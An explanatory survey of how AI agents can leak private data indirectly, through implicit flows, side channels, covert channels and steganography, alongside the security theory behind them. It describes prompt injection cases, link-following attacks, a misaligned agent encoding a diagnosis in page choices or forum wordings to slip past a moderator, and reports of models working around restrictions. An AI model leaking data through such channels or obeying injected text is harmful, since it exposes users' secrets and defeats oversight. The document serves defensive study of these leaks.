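# Implicit flows and covert channels through which AI agents can leak information

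## What it means for an AI agent to leak information indirectly

An AI agent is a language model that “runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal”, as Willison (2025) puts it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. It calls tools such as web search, email or code execution, reads the results, and continues until it has finished the task. To be useful, an agent usually has to read private material, such as mail, medical letters or company files. It can leak a secret directly, by writing it into something that leaves the system, or indirectly, by acting on it in a way that lets someone watching its behaviour work out what it read. A filter that searches outputs for secrets will miss indirect leaks, because the outputs don't contain the secret. Computer scientists have studied this problem in ordinary programs since the early 1970s.

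Suppose that an assistant has read a letter containing its user's diagnosis, which is one of 16 conditions that are equally likely to an outsider. The user asks for something to read about living with the condition. A public health website has four pages, each covering a different four of the 16 conditions, and the assistant opens the one that covers the user's. Its request contains the address of a public page and no medical detail about the user. But the website's owner knows which conditions each page covers and can now rule out 12 of the 16, which raises the chance of guessing the diagnosis from one in 16 to one in four. If the assistant had opened the same page whatever the diagnosis, the owner would have learned nothing about the diagnosis from the visit.

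### The agent loop and who can watch it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop. The developer supplies standing instructions and the user adds a task. The application passes both to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model replies either with text for the user or with a tool call, which is a request to run a function with arguments the model has chosen. Only the application runs functions. It decides whether to carry out the call, adds the result to the conversation, and returns the whole conversation to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

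Because the model receives the whole conversation again at each step, a diagnosis that the assistant read at the start can affect a choice it makes twenty steps later. Web pages the assistant reads also become part of the conversation. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) inspected the code and execution traces of four agents and found the same cycle in all of them. What the agent fetches mixes with the user's private context, and the two together shape the next request. A website can therefore both observe the agent and influence which choice it faces next.

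Outsiders do not normally see the model's reasoning. Costa and colleagues assume an adversary who cannot read the exchanges with the model but can see the effects of some tool calls (even a web search may show up in a site's visitor statistics). What leaks therefore depends on where the observer stands:

- The user sees the final answer and perhaps a log of the steps.
- A website's owner sees the requests that reach that website, with their number, order and timing, and nothing of the agent's traffic to other sites.
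- A network eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, can see which sites the agent contacts and the size and timing of the encrypted packets, but not their contents. In the diagnosis example the eavesdropper learns that the assistant visited a health website, and would have to guess the page from something like its size.
- Another agent sees the messages it receives, including their wording and how long they took to arrive.

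In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) argue that a system protects a secret only relative to some model of what attackers can observe. They give the example of a smart card, which draws its electricity from a terminal that its owner may have no reason to trust. A program whose code looks secure can therefore leak information through the card's power consumption.

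### Flows, channels and hidden messages

In the study of programs, as Sabelfeld and Myers explain, an explicit flow copies confidential data directly into a public variable, while an implicit flow arises from the program's branching. If the assistant types the name of the condition into the website's search box, the flow is explicit because the output contains secret data, even if the assistant first translates or scrambles the name. If it opens the page that fits the condition, the flow is implicit because the output contains no secret data, but the secret determined which output appeared. A secret can also determine whether any output appears. If the assistant looks for reading material only when the condition is serious, a website owner who expected a visit learns something when none comes.

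"Explicit" and "implicit" describe how a secret gets into the agent's output. Other terms describe how an observer reads the secret and whether anyone intended that. A side channel is a by-product of normal operation from which an observer infers a secret without the sender's cooperation. The page visit is a side channel as well as an implicit flow. The assistant's response time would also be a side channel if the assistant needed longer to reason about rare conditions.

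A covert channel is a means of communication that the system's designers did not intend to carry information. In the textbook case, the sender leaks information deliberately. Suppose the assistant and the website's owner have agreed on a code in advance. The four pages could then be about gardening instead of medicine and still convey the diagnosis. Two visits in a row give 4 × 4 = 16 possible ordered pairs, enough to identify the diagnosis exactly, whereas an honest assistant that returns to its page tells the owner nothing new. Unlike an accidental leak, an arranged one does not depend on what the options are about, only on how many distinguishable things the agent can do.

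Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one so that an inspector does not know it exists. Suppose a user asks the assistant to post a question about hospital parking on a public forum. If the assistant picks one of 16 natural wordings according to a code, an accomplice can read a diagnosis from a post that looks to the moderator like a question about parking. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen distinguishes covert channels from information hiding, the family that includes steganography, by what the rules permit. The parties to a covert channel are forbidden to communicate but do so anyway by affecting some shared resource. In information hiding, the parties may communicate, but a censor restricts the content, so they hide forbidden information in what the censor allows.

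### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the problem of keeping secrets inside a program. Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Known techniques could already stop the service from opening files it had no right to, but it was much harder to stop it from passing data it had legitimately received to its own owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak is worse than a badly done job because it generally leaves no evidence, such as wrong outputs.

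One of Lampson's examples is the bill. The service charges for its work and its owner must get a copy of the bill, so the customer cannot simply forbid the message. But the service sets the amount. If the confidential data were a diagnosis, the owner could learn from a charge of $40.07 instead of $40.00 that it was the seventh condition on a list of 16, and the amount would look plausible to the customer. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That would be a good result for a long document, but it would not protect the diagnosis, because four bits are enough to pick one condition out of 16.

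Lampson preferred to remove the channel. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would do this, but he dismissed it as quite impractical. He proposed masking instead, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into the channel. For billing, the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the bill, and the service can only accept or reject it, much as in industrial purchasing. (A rejection is still a signal if the service can issue it after seeing the data, and the same problem arises with agents that refuse requests.) For channels such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine, the operating system has to make that effect match what the customer specifies, for instance by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. This can use a lot of computing resources. If the customer will accept some leakage, Lampson's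 less demanding alternative is to bound the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry.

Both remedies also apply to the diagnosis. To mask the page visit, the application can fetch all four pages every time and let the assistant choose among local copies, so that the owner sees the same four requests whatever the diagnosis. To reduce capacity, the website could merge its four pages into two, each covering eight conditions. The owner would then have eight candidates instead of four.

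Designers of agent systems have returned to the easier remedy of limiting covert channels rather than eliminating them. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, treats some covert channels as impossible to eliminate, including the interval between calls, the length of an output, the decision to make a call, and the choice among legitimate phrasings. It would release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, impose templates, and limit rates, so that what remains is too slow to exploit easily and simple enough to monitor. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that a sender who can choose what to transmit may use even a tiny remaining capacity to send the most damaging fact.

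The use of “covert channel” has changed since 1973, and recent papers do not always mean that someone is sending information deliberately. Lampson kept “covert” for channels “not intended for information transfer at all” and classed the bill as a “legitimate” channel. Schroeder de Witt, describing the same example, calls the bill a covert channel. Sabelfeld and Myers list implicit flows as one category of covert channel, alongside timing and power consumption. Liang and colleagues write of a “behavioral covert channel” when a website infers a user's question from the links an agent follows, although the agent in their experiments is not trying to communicate anything to anyone. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, call a very similar leak a “behavioural side channel”, which seems the better name.

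### Accident, manipulation and intent

Shahriar and colleagues studied agents that leak information by accident. In one scenario, an agent looks up its user's role in a trade union and later registers the user for a community event, where it can sign up through the union or continue without naming any organisation. The user has told it not to reveal personal details to any website. Across 20 such scenarios, agents that held a private fact picked the option matching it in 61.1% of sessions, compared with 1.2% when they held a different fact, so a general preference for certain options cannot explain the result. Nobody had attacked these agents, and they had no incentive to leak. The websites were simple local mock-ups, and rates on real ones may differ.

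An outsider can also manipulate the agent through text, a technique called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The model may follow the hidden instructions because developers put their own instructions and the untrusted document in the same prompt, and the model, which only predicts the next piece of text, has no built-in boundary between them. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely fix this vulnerability.

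Injected text can contain a direct request for secrets. The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) that ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool had returned 7,153 bytes of English addressed to the AI agent making them. The text included requests for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the agent's task and the agent's instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied, but doing so would have produced an explicit flow. Liang and colleagues consider an attacker who never asks for the secret. He plants a reference link in a page that the agent is reading. The link leads to a site offering several further references, and the agent's choices among them reveal what it is working on. The leak falls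 somewhere between accident and manipulation because the agent is still following its task, but the attacker supplied the links.

A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those of its developers and users, might leak information on purpose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists “model misbehavior” as a separate risk from careless or malicious users and outside attackers, and reports that Claude models have sometimes worked around restrictions to complete a task. These cases are evidence that a model will bypass restrictions, but only weak evidence that one would deliberately leak a secret, because the models were trying to do work they had been given.

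The cause matters because most defences work on only part of the chain that leads to a leak. Screening incoming text for hostile instructions can stop some injections, but it does not protect the trade union member, because the event website contained no hostile text. It also does not stop a model that already intends to leak, since that model needs no outside prompting. Checks on outgoing data can miss leaks too. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that tags data as secret or untrusted and blocks tool calls that would break a policy on those tags. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection attack in a standard benchmark. But when Liang and colleagues tested four defences, including FIDES, against their link-following attack, none lowered the attacker's score by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the agent's requests contained no secret data to block.

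Telling an agent to be discreet can work only if the agent is trying to comply, since one that is trying to leak will ignore the instruction. Some agents in *AgentTell* avoided the revealing option and gave the user's instruction as their reason, but every session included that instruction, so the study cannot show how much it helped. Similarly, random delays may well hide an accidental timing signal that an observer sees once, but a deliberate sender can repeat the signal. Lampson noted that a suitable encoding gets information through a noisy channel however small the program's effect on the channel, as long as the effect is not zero.

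Fetching all four pages works the same way against all three causes, provided that the application enforces it rather than the model. Anthropic similarly argues that if passwords and keys never enter the agent's closed environment, nobody can extract them from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. Once the page visit is masked, an assistant that leaked by accident will not look for another way to reveal the diagnosis, but one that leaks on purpose can still try to signal it through when it requests the four pages.

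## Implicit flows and noninterference in programs

The theory of implicit flows comes from ordinary programs, where a reviewer can read the code and find every line at which a secret determines what the program does next. A language model has no such lines, but the theory is still useful for agents because it defines a leak exactly and explains why some obvious checks for leaks fail.

### Labels that only move upward

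In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) labeled every piece of data and every place that can hold it, and set a rule for which labels information may flow between. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret, and lets public data flow into secret variables but not the reverse.

Her richer example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of categories, and data may flow only to a place whose label includes all the data's categories. Medical data may enter a file labelled {medical, financial}, but not one labelled {financial}. When a program combines data with different labels, the result's label is their join, the lowest label that all the inputs may flow to. A letter computed from a diagnosis and a bank balance is therefore labelled {medical, financial} and may not enter a file labelled {financial}.

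Labels ordered in this way, with a join for every pair, form a lattice. Denning argued that this structure follows from the meaning of information flow. If data may go from A to B and from B to C, the rule must also allow A to C, or a program could bypass the restriction by sending the data through B. The join must be at least as high as each input's label, or a program could give a secret number a lower label by adding zero to it.

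### Copying a bit without assigning it

The rule is easy to apply when a program copies data outright. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a two-line program that never does so:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Let x be a secret bit and y a public variable. The program sets y to 1, then changes y to 0 if x is 0. It writes only public constants into y, yet y always ends up equal to x. Information about x reaches y even when x is 1 and the second assignment never runs.

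A program-counter label catches this. The program counter is the machine's record of which instruction it has reached, and Denning credits J. S. Fenton with observing that it needs its own label. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the condition's label to the program counter's label. Inside the branch, an assignment is legal only if the program counter's label, joined with the labels of the data on the right-hand side, may flow into the variable on the left. In the example, the condition uses x, so the program counter becomes secret and the assignment to y breaks the rule, even though 0 is public. After the branch, the label returns to public, which is safe because the program reaches the next line whatever the value of x.

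Denning and Denning put the check into the compiler, so it happens before the program runs. For every conditional and loop, the compiler verifies that the condition's label may flow to each variable assigned in any branch. They proved that the compiler certifies only programs that are secure under their definition.

The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that sets y to 0 in both branches or one that overwrites y with a constant immediately afterwards. No test can be exact, because a branch may depend on whether some arbitrary computation ever finishes, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Denning and Denning therefore have the compiler reject any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if no run could produce that flow.

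### A property of pairs of runs

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined the goal, noninterference, separately from mechanisms such as labels. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, take any sequence of commands *w*, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. Every member of the second group must see the same output after *w* as after *p*(*w*).

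For a program that starts with some secret and some public values, Sabelfeld and Myers write the condition over pairs of runs:

> for all *s*₁ and *s*₂: if *s*₁ =ₗ *s*₂, then *C*(*s*₁) ≈ₗ *C*(*s*₂)

*C* is the program, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two starting states. =ₗ means that the states agree on every public value, though their secrets may differ. ≈ₗ means that an observer who sees only public things cannot tell the two resulting behaviours apart. The two-line program fails the test because it ends with different values of y when it starts with x = 0 and with x = 1, even if y starts the same both times. One such pair of starting states shows a leak, but a proof of security has to cover all pairs that agree on public values.

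A log of a single run can't show whether a program leaks its secret. Suppose a log shows that y ended as 0. The two-line program produces that log when x is 0, but so does a program that always sets y to 0 and leaks nothing. The programs differ in what they would have done if the secret had been different, which the log doesn't record. Similarly, the log of the assistant's page visit doesn't show which page it would have opened for a different diagnosis, which is why Shahriar and colleagues compared agents that held different facts.

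The formula depends heavily on what the observer can distinguish. If a program makes random choices, a sound definition has to compare the probabilities of its outputs as the secret changes. Requiring only that the set of possible outputs stay the same is too weak, as Sabelfeld and Myers show with a program that sometimes prints a secret four-digit PIN and otherwise prints a random four-digit number. Any number can appear whatever the PIN is, so the program meets the weaker requirement. But if it prints the PIN one time in ten, the true PIN appears more than a thousand times as often as any other number, and an observer who can run the program repeatedly will soon spot it. A language model's words are usually sampled at random too, so a fair comparison between two runs has to compare their output distributions.

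### The branch not taken

A compiler can check both branches because the code and its labels are available before the program runs. This is often impractical in a language such as JavaScript, where types and much else are determined only at run time. The alternative is to track labels as the program runs, but the tracker then covers only the branch that the program takes.

If every variable has a fixed label, this does no harm. Fenton designed a machine that skips a forbidden assignment. It leaves y at 1 in the two-line program whatever x is, so nothing leaks through y. But Denning noticed that the machine's record of skipped operations can become a channel. A malicious program could cause x violations and let its owner count them in the record. Keeping no record would close the channel but would make legitimate programs harder to debug.

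Fixed labels are inflexible, though, so many trackers let a variable's label change with its contents. Marking a variable secret whenever the program assigns to it inside a secret branch does not prevent every leak, as the following example from *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) shows. The value of x is secret, and everything else starts out public.

| Step | If x is false | If x is true |
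|---|---|---|
| Set y and z to true | both public | both public |
| If x, set y to false | skipped: y stays true and public | y becomes false and secret |
| If y, set z to false | z becomes false and stays public | skipped: z stays true and public |
| Publish z | false | true |

In both runs, the published value equals x but is labelled public. The cause is the second step, where y becomes secret in one run and stays public in the other, although its value depends on x in both. In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues use the term "hidden implicit flow" for a flow caused by a branch that did not run.

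One remedy is to keep the program counter labeled secret for the rest of the run once a secret has affected it. This is safe, but everything the program later writes becomes secret too, a problem called label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers judge that label creep makes such systems too restrictive for general use. Denning's remedy was to have the compiler work out which variables the skipped branch could have changed and raise the labels on those variables anyway, which again requires access to the code.

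The no-sensitive-upgrade rule needs neither. It stops a program that tries to assign to a variable whose current contents are public while the program counter is secret. (In a lattice with more than two labels, the assignment is allowed only if the program counter's label can flow to the variable's existing label.) Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, used this run-time check to guarantee noninterference for a JavaScript-like language without analysing the code beforehand. In the example, the rule halts the run at the second step when x is true, so no run finishes with a secret under a public label.

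The rule also stops legitimate runs. Austin and Flanagan give a program that sets y to true, changes it to false if x is true, sets it back to true and then publishes it. The program always publishes true, so it leaks nothing, but the rule still halts it whenever x is true. Anyone who notices the halt learns that x is true, so the rule itself introduces a leak.

Austin and Flanagan's own proposal gives the doubtful variable a third label, "partially leaked", and lets the program continue until it branches on that variable. The harmless program then finishes, because it overwrites y before any branch depends on it. The leaking program still halts, one step later than before. Programmers can avoid the halt by marking y secret just before the branch, so that it has the same label in both runs. Austin and Flanagan proved that every run that finishes under no-sensitive-upgrade also finishes under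 their rule.

Russo and Sabelfeld argue in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that purely run-time tracking is fundamentally limited once labels can change. A tracker that follows only one run must either miss some leaks or stop some programs that a compiler, which can analyze both branches, would have accepted.

### Stopping, stalling and taking time

Most of these guarantees are termination-insensitive, which usually means that noninterference has to hold only between pairs of runs that both finish. A program that loops forever if the secret is 0, and otherwise sets a public variable to 0, satisfies this condition, even though anyone who sees it finish learns that the secret is not 0. Researchers accepted this weakness because avoiding it is awkward. One strict approach bans every loop whose condition depends on a secret, which rules out much ordinary code. They also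 thought that the leak was small, since whether a program finishes reveals only one bit per run.

Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), showed that the one-bit argument fails as soon as a program can produce output along the way. Their example counts upward:

```
for i = 0 to max
    output i
    if i = secret then loop forever
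```

Someone watching the output sees the numbers stop, and the last one is the secret. Checks in the style of Denning and Denning still accept the program, because the output line lies outside the branch that depends on the secret and the branch assigns nothing. The tools Jif for Java, FlowCaml, and the SPARK Examiner for Ada all accept programs of this kind. A leak through how far a program gets is now usually called a progress leak.

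A crash can leak a secret as well as an endless loop can. Denning and Denning had already described a program that repeatedly adds a secret number to a running total and reports how many additions it has made. The program stops when the total exceeds the largest number the machine can hold, and dividing that number by the last count gives the approximate secret. Denning and Denning proposed disabling all such interruptions except those the programmer had declared, which the compiler could then check.

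Askarov and colleagues also proved that such a program can do essentially no better than count. In a program that satisfies their version of termination-insensitive noninterference, the secret can affect whether there is a next output, but not what it is. At each step the observer sees either the one possible output or silence, so after *t* steps there are at most *t* + 1 distinguishable outcomes. A secret of *N* bits has 2^*N* possible values, so a program that always reveals it exactly needs at least 2^*N* − 1 steps. If all values are equally likely, an observer who watches *t* steps and then guesses is right with probability at most (*t* + 1)/2^*N*.

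This is a strong guarantee for long secrets but almost none for short ones. On a 3 GHz computer, Askarov and colleagues extracted a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. They estimated that a credit card number, at about 50 bits, would take about 18.5 days, and they considered a 128-bit encryption key out of reach. But one of 16 diagnoses is only a four-bit secret, and a program that counts to 15 can reveal it completely. The bound on guessing also assumes that every value is equally likely, which is true of a well-made key but not of diagnoses.

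Denning and Denning's method also could not check for leaks through running time, power consumption, noise or electromagnetic radiation. In a parallel program, a delay that depends on a secret can affect the value of a public variable. In an example from Sabelfeld and Myers, one thread takes longer if the secret is 1 and then writes 1 to a public variable, while another thread immediately writes 0 to the same variable. If the two threads take turns on the processor, the first thread is likely to write last when the secret is 1, so the variable is likely to end up holding the secret.

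The definition can cover timing if ≈ₗ also requires both runs to take the same number of steps. Johan Agat's method adds dummy work to each branch to match what the other branch does, so that both take equally long. But on a real machine, steps can take different amounts of time. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program that executes the same number of instructions whatever the secret is, but probably runs faster for one value because that branch has already loaded a number that the program needs later into the cache. A proof of timing security therefore holds only for the machine model it uses. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* notes that published attacks through timing and termination work in practice, and expects attackers to use them more as other routes close.

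### Releasing secrets on purpose

Full noninterference would also forbid many useful programs. A password checker has to reply "yes" or "no", and the reply depends on the secret password. An encrypted message depends on the text inside it, but is meant to be sent over a public network. An assistant that books an appointment at a cancer clinic has to tell the clinic something about its user. Such systems need declassification, a deliberate and authorised release of information derived from a secret. In a design by Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, the label on a piece of data records who may authorise its release, so that a program acting for one person cannot give away another's data.

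A declassification is an exception to the policy, and someone who can influence what is released under it may extract more than its author intended. Suppose the user allows the assistant to send one item from the medical letter, the date of the appointment, to a travel website. If text on the website can cause the assistant to put the diagnosis in the date field, the assistant will send the diagnosis under a permission that the user gave only for the date. A check that tests only whether the user gave permission will not prevent this.

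Steve Zdancewic and Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification to rule this out. As Sabelfeld and Myers summarise it, an active attacker, who can affect how the system behaves, must learn no more than a passive one, who only watches. The condition assumes that whatever the passive attacker sees is meant to be visible. In the travel example, a passive attacker watching the website learns the date, but an active one learns the diagnosis, so the release is not robust.

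Labels can help to enforce this if they also record how far data can be trusted. These integrity labels keep untrusted data from flowing into important decisions, just as confidentiality labels keep secrets from flowing to the wrong places. A system could then refuse to declassify anything if text from the website affected the choice of what to release. That text can affect the choice through a branch as easily as through a copy, so a tracker of integrity labels has the same problem with branches not taken.

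Robustness does not limit how much information the intended release reveals. A correct PIN checker reveals a little with each answer, because every "no" rules out one number. A single guess at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which a bank may well accept. Without a limit on attempts, an attacker needs at most 9,999 guesses to know the PIN for certain.

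## Measuring a leak in bits

A PIN checker and a program that prints the PIN both violate noninterference. To tell a tolerable leak from a serious one, researchers measure how much an observer learns. Most start from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which measures information in bits.

### Uncertainty before and after

The entropy of a secret is an observer's average uncertainty about it before any output appears. If the secret *S* takes the value *s* with probability *p*(*s*), its entropy is

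> *H*(*S*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log₂(1/*p*(*s*))

The entropy of 16 equally likely diagnoses is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Uneven probabilities lower it. If one diagnosis has a probability of one half and the other 15 share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.95 bits.

After seeing an output *O*, such as the page that the assistant opened, the observer usually still has some uncertainty. The conditional entropy *H*(*S*|*O*) is what remains, averaged over the possible outputs. The mutual information is the difference:

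> *I*(*S*;*O*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*O*)

If all 16 diagnoses are equally likely, the page visit leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it reveals 2 of the 4 bits. In the uneven case it reveals about 1.6 of the 2.95 bits on average.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of the secret can produce:

> *C* = max *I*(*S*;*O*), taken over all distributions *p*(*s*)

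One choice among four pages has a capacity of 2 bits. Capacity is useful when nobody knows how likely each secret is. It also fits a deliberate sender, who can choose how often to use each signal.

As with noninterference, none of this can be measured from a single run. Shahriar and colleagues treat a leak as a property of one session and a channel as a property of the distribution over sessions.

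### Counting what the observer can tell apart

A simple upper bound needs no probabilities at all. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*S*). In a deterministic system the secret fixes the output, which makes *H*(*O*|*S*) zero and leaves only *H*(*O*). The entropy of something with *n* possible values is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and it is then log₂ *n*. Therefore

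> *I*(*S*;*O*) = *H*(*O*) ≤ log₂ *n*

where *n* is the number of outputs that the observer can tell apart. Random behaviour cannot break the bound, because *H*(*O*|*S*) is never negative and can only reduce the leak.

Opening no page also counts as an outcome, so an assistant that may open one of four pages or none has five possible outcomes, and the bound rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Liang and colleagues list the theoretical capacities of several signals that a website can observe: log₂ *k* for a choice among *k* links, log₂ *b* for *b* distinguishable delays or sizes, and log₂(*m*!) for the order in which an agent fetches *m* resources. Even if the application fetches all four health pages every time, it also has to fix their order, because the 24 possible orders can carry 4.58 bits, more than the whole diagnosis.

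Over *t* uses there are at most *n*ᵗ distinguishable sequences, and log₂(*n*ᵗ) = *t* log₂ *n*, so the bounds add up. Two choices among four pages can reveal all 4 bits. This can happen without the agent's cooperation if the website changes the options between visits. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an agent researching influenza in children first picks a reference on biological mechanisms over one on clinical outcomes, then one on immune response over one on pathogenesis. Similarly, the health website could follow the first visit with four new pages, one for each remaining condition, and an honest assistant's second choice would reveal the diagnosis.

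Repeated outputs often reveal less than the sum of what each could reveal at most. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two ways of questioning a secret, which a four-digit PIN can illustrate. Fourteen answers to "is the PIN equal to this number?" can sort the 10,000 PINs into at most 15 groups, while fourteen answers to "is the PIN larger than this number?" can separate 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values, enough to find any PIN. Each answer carries at most one bit in both cases, so limiting the number of questions does little to protect the secret unless the limit also restricts which questions are allowed.

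*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies this accounting to attacks on language models. The minimum number of queries to reach an error rate ε is log(1/ε) divided by the mutual information per query, so doubling the leak per query halves the minimum. Experiments on seven models closely followed this inverse relation. Exposing a model's reasoning or its scores for candidate next words added about half a bit per query. It also cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak (an attack that gets a model to break its rules) from thousands to tens.

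### An attacker with one guess

Smith argued that Shannon's measure can mislead badly when an attacker gets a single guess. He compared two programs, here applied to a secret that is equally likely to be any 64-bit number:

```
A: if secret is divisible by 8 then output secret
   else output 1

B: output the last 9 bits of secret
```

When the secret is divisible by 8, which happens an eighth of the time, program A reveals all of it. Otherwise it reveals almost nothing. Program B always reveals 9 bits and never the other 55.

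| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Entropy remaining | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance that one guess is right | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The 8.17 bits for A are an average over its possible outputs. The output 1 has a probability of about 7/8 and contributes 0.17 bits. The outputs that reveal the secret carry 64 bits each and occur an eighth of the time, so together they contribute 8 bits. By this measure B leaks more than A, although an attacker with one guess is much more likely to learn the secret from A.

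Smith's alternative starts from the attacker's chance of success. The vulnerability *V*(*S*) is the probability of the most likely secret, and *V*(*S*|*O*) is the average chance that the best guess is right after the attacker has seen the output. Taking log₂(1/*V*) converts vulnerability into bits and gives a quantity called min-entropy. The leakage is the drop in min-entropy:

> min-entropy leakage = log₂(*V*(*S*|*O*) / *V*(*S*))

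If the program is deterministic and all *N* secrets are equally likely, the chance of success rises from 1/*N* to *n*/*N*, so the leakage is log₂ *n*, the same as the capacity. Program A has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs and B has 2⁹, which gives the last row of the table.

The two measures also agree on the page visit when all diagnoses are equally likely, because the chance of a correct guess rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a leak of 2 bits. They disagree in the uneven case. An observer who always guesses the common condition is right half the time before the visit, and the best guess after it is right 60% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 0.26 bits, compared with 1.6 bits of mutual information. This average understates the leak for a user with a rare condition on one of the other three pages, since the visit raises the probability that the observer assigns to that user's true diagnosis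 from 1/30 to 1/4.

Min-entropy leakage suits an attacker who gets one try, such as a thief with a bank card that locks after a wrong PIN. It also gives a bound for an attacker who gets a few tries, because *m* guesses succeed with probability at most *m* times the vulnerability. If wrong guesses have no consequences, the number of guesses needed matters more. Smith illustrates this with a third program, which always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. Its min-entropy leakage is almost the same as A's, but an attacker with eight guesses always defeats it. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because the attacker can tell when A has revealed the secret and guess only then. Mutual information and capacity are better suited to a sender who transmits a long file over many uses of a channel, where the average rate determines how long the transfer takes.

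### Noise

An observer may misread a signal, for instance because a request goes missing or a network delay hides a pause. Suppose that a channel has *k* symbols, that the observer misreads a symbol with probability *e*, and that all *k* − 1 wrong readings are equally likely. Whatever symbol the sender uses, the uncertainty about the reading is *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*k* − 1). The first term covers whether an error occurs and the second covers which error it is, with

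> *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

The entropy of the readings is at most log₂ *k*, which the sender achieves by using all symbols equally often. Subtracting one from the other gives the capacity of the symmetric channel:

> *C* = log₂ *k* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*k* − 1)

With four pages and no errors, the channel's capacity is 2 bits. Liang and colleagues decoded a four-way choice with 93.8% accuracy, which would give about 1.57 bits if the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers. If half of all readings are wrong, the capacity falls to 0.21 bits. It reaches zero when the observer is right only a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing.

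Shannon proved a precise version of Lampson's point that suitable coding gets information through a noisy channel. At any rate below capacity, coding can make errors as rare as desired. At 0.21 bits per use, a diagnosis would take about 19 uses with ideal coding, and somewhat more in practice because the most efficient codes don't work for short messages. A recollection on Multicians, a site about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which text typed into one program appeared in another shortly afterward, with occasional wrong letters. A colleague pointed out that suitable coding could reach similar speeds through many other shared parts of the machine.

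Adding noise can still be worthwhile. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, reports that dummy programs competing for the same resources can cut the speed of typical channels by up to about 75%, though they also tend to slow the system for other users. Randomising the clocks that programs can read reduced performance by only 5–6% on one VAX computer.

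### Finding the channels

Designers have to find a channel before they can measure it. Analysts traditionally distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can look up, such as whether a file is locked. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver needs a clock to notice. Gligor sees no fundamental theoretical difference between them, since replacing a stored signal with a clock reading can turn one into the other. The distinction still mattered in practice, because the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria required a search for timing channels only in their higher security classes.

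Early searches for covert channels were mostly improvised, until Kemmerer (1983) introduced a systematic method in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*. The analyst makes a table of every attribute of the resources that programs share and every operation that programs can perform. An R marks an operation that references the attribute, and an M marks one that can modify it.

Suppose two agents work in separate workspaces on one machine but share a package cache, a store of software the machine has already downloaded. Agent A has read the medical letter. Agent B has not, but it can contact outsiders. Both can install a package, list the cached packages, or clear the cache. Installing a package downloads it only if the cache lacks it. An administrator's log, which neither agent can read, records installations and clearances.

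| Shared attribute | Install | List | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which packages are in the cache | R, M | R | M |
| Contents of a package | R | | |
| Administrator's log | M | | M |

Only a row with both an R and an M can be a channel, which rules out the package contents and the log and leaves the first row. The analyst then checks whether the sender can force a change, the receiver can detect it, and the two can act in the right order. Agent A can install selected packages and B can list the cache afterwards, so this is a storage channel. Four packages, each present or absent, have 16 combinations, which is enough to encode the diagnosis. Even if A is honest, B may learn something about A's task from the packages A needs.

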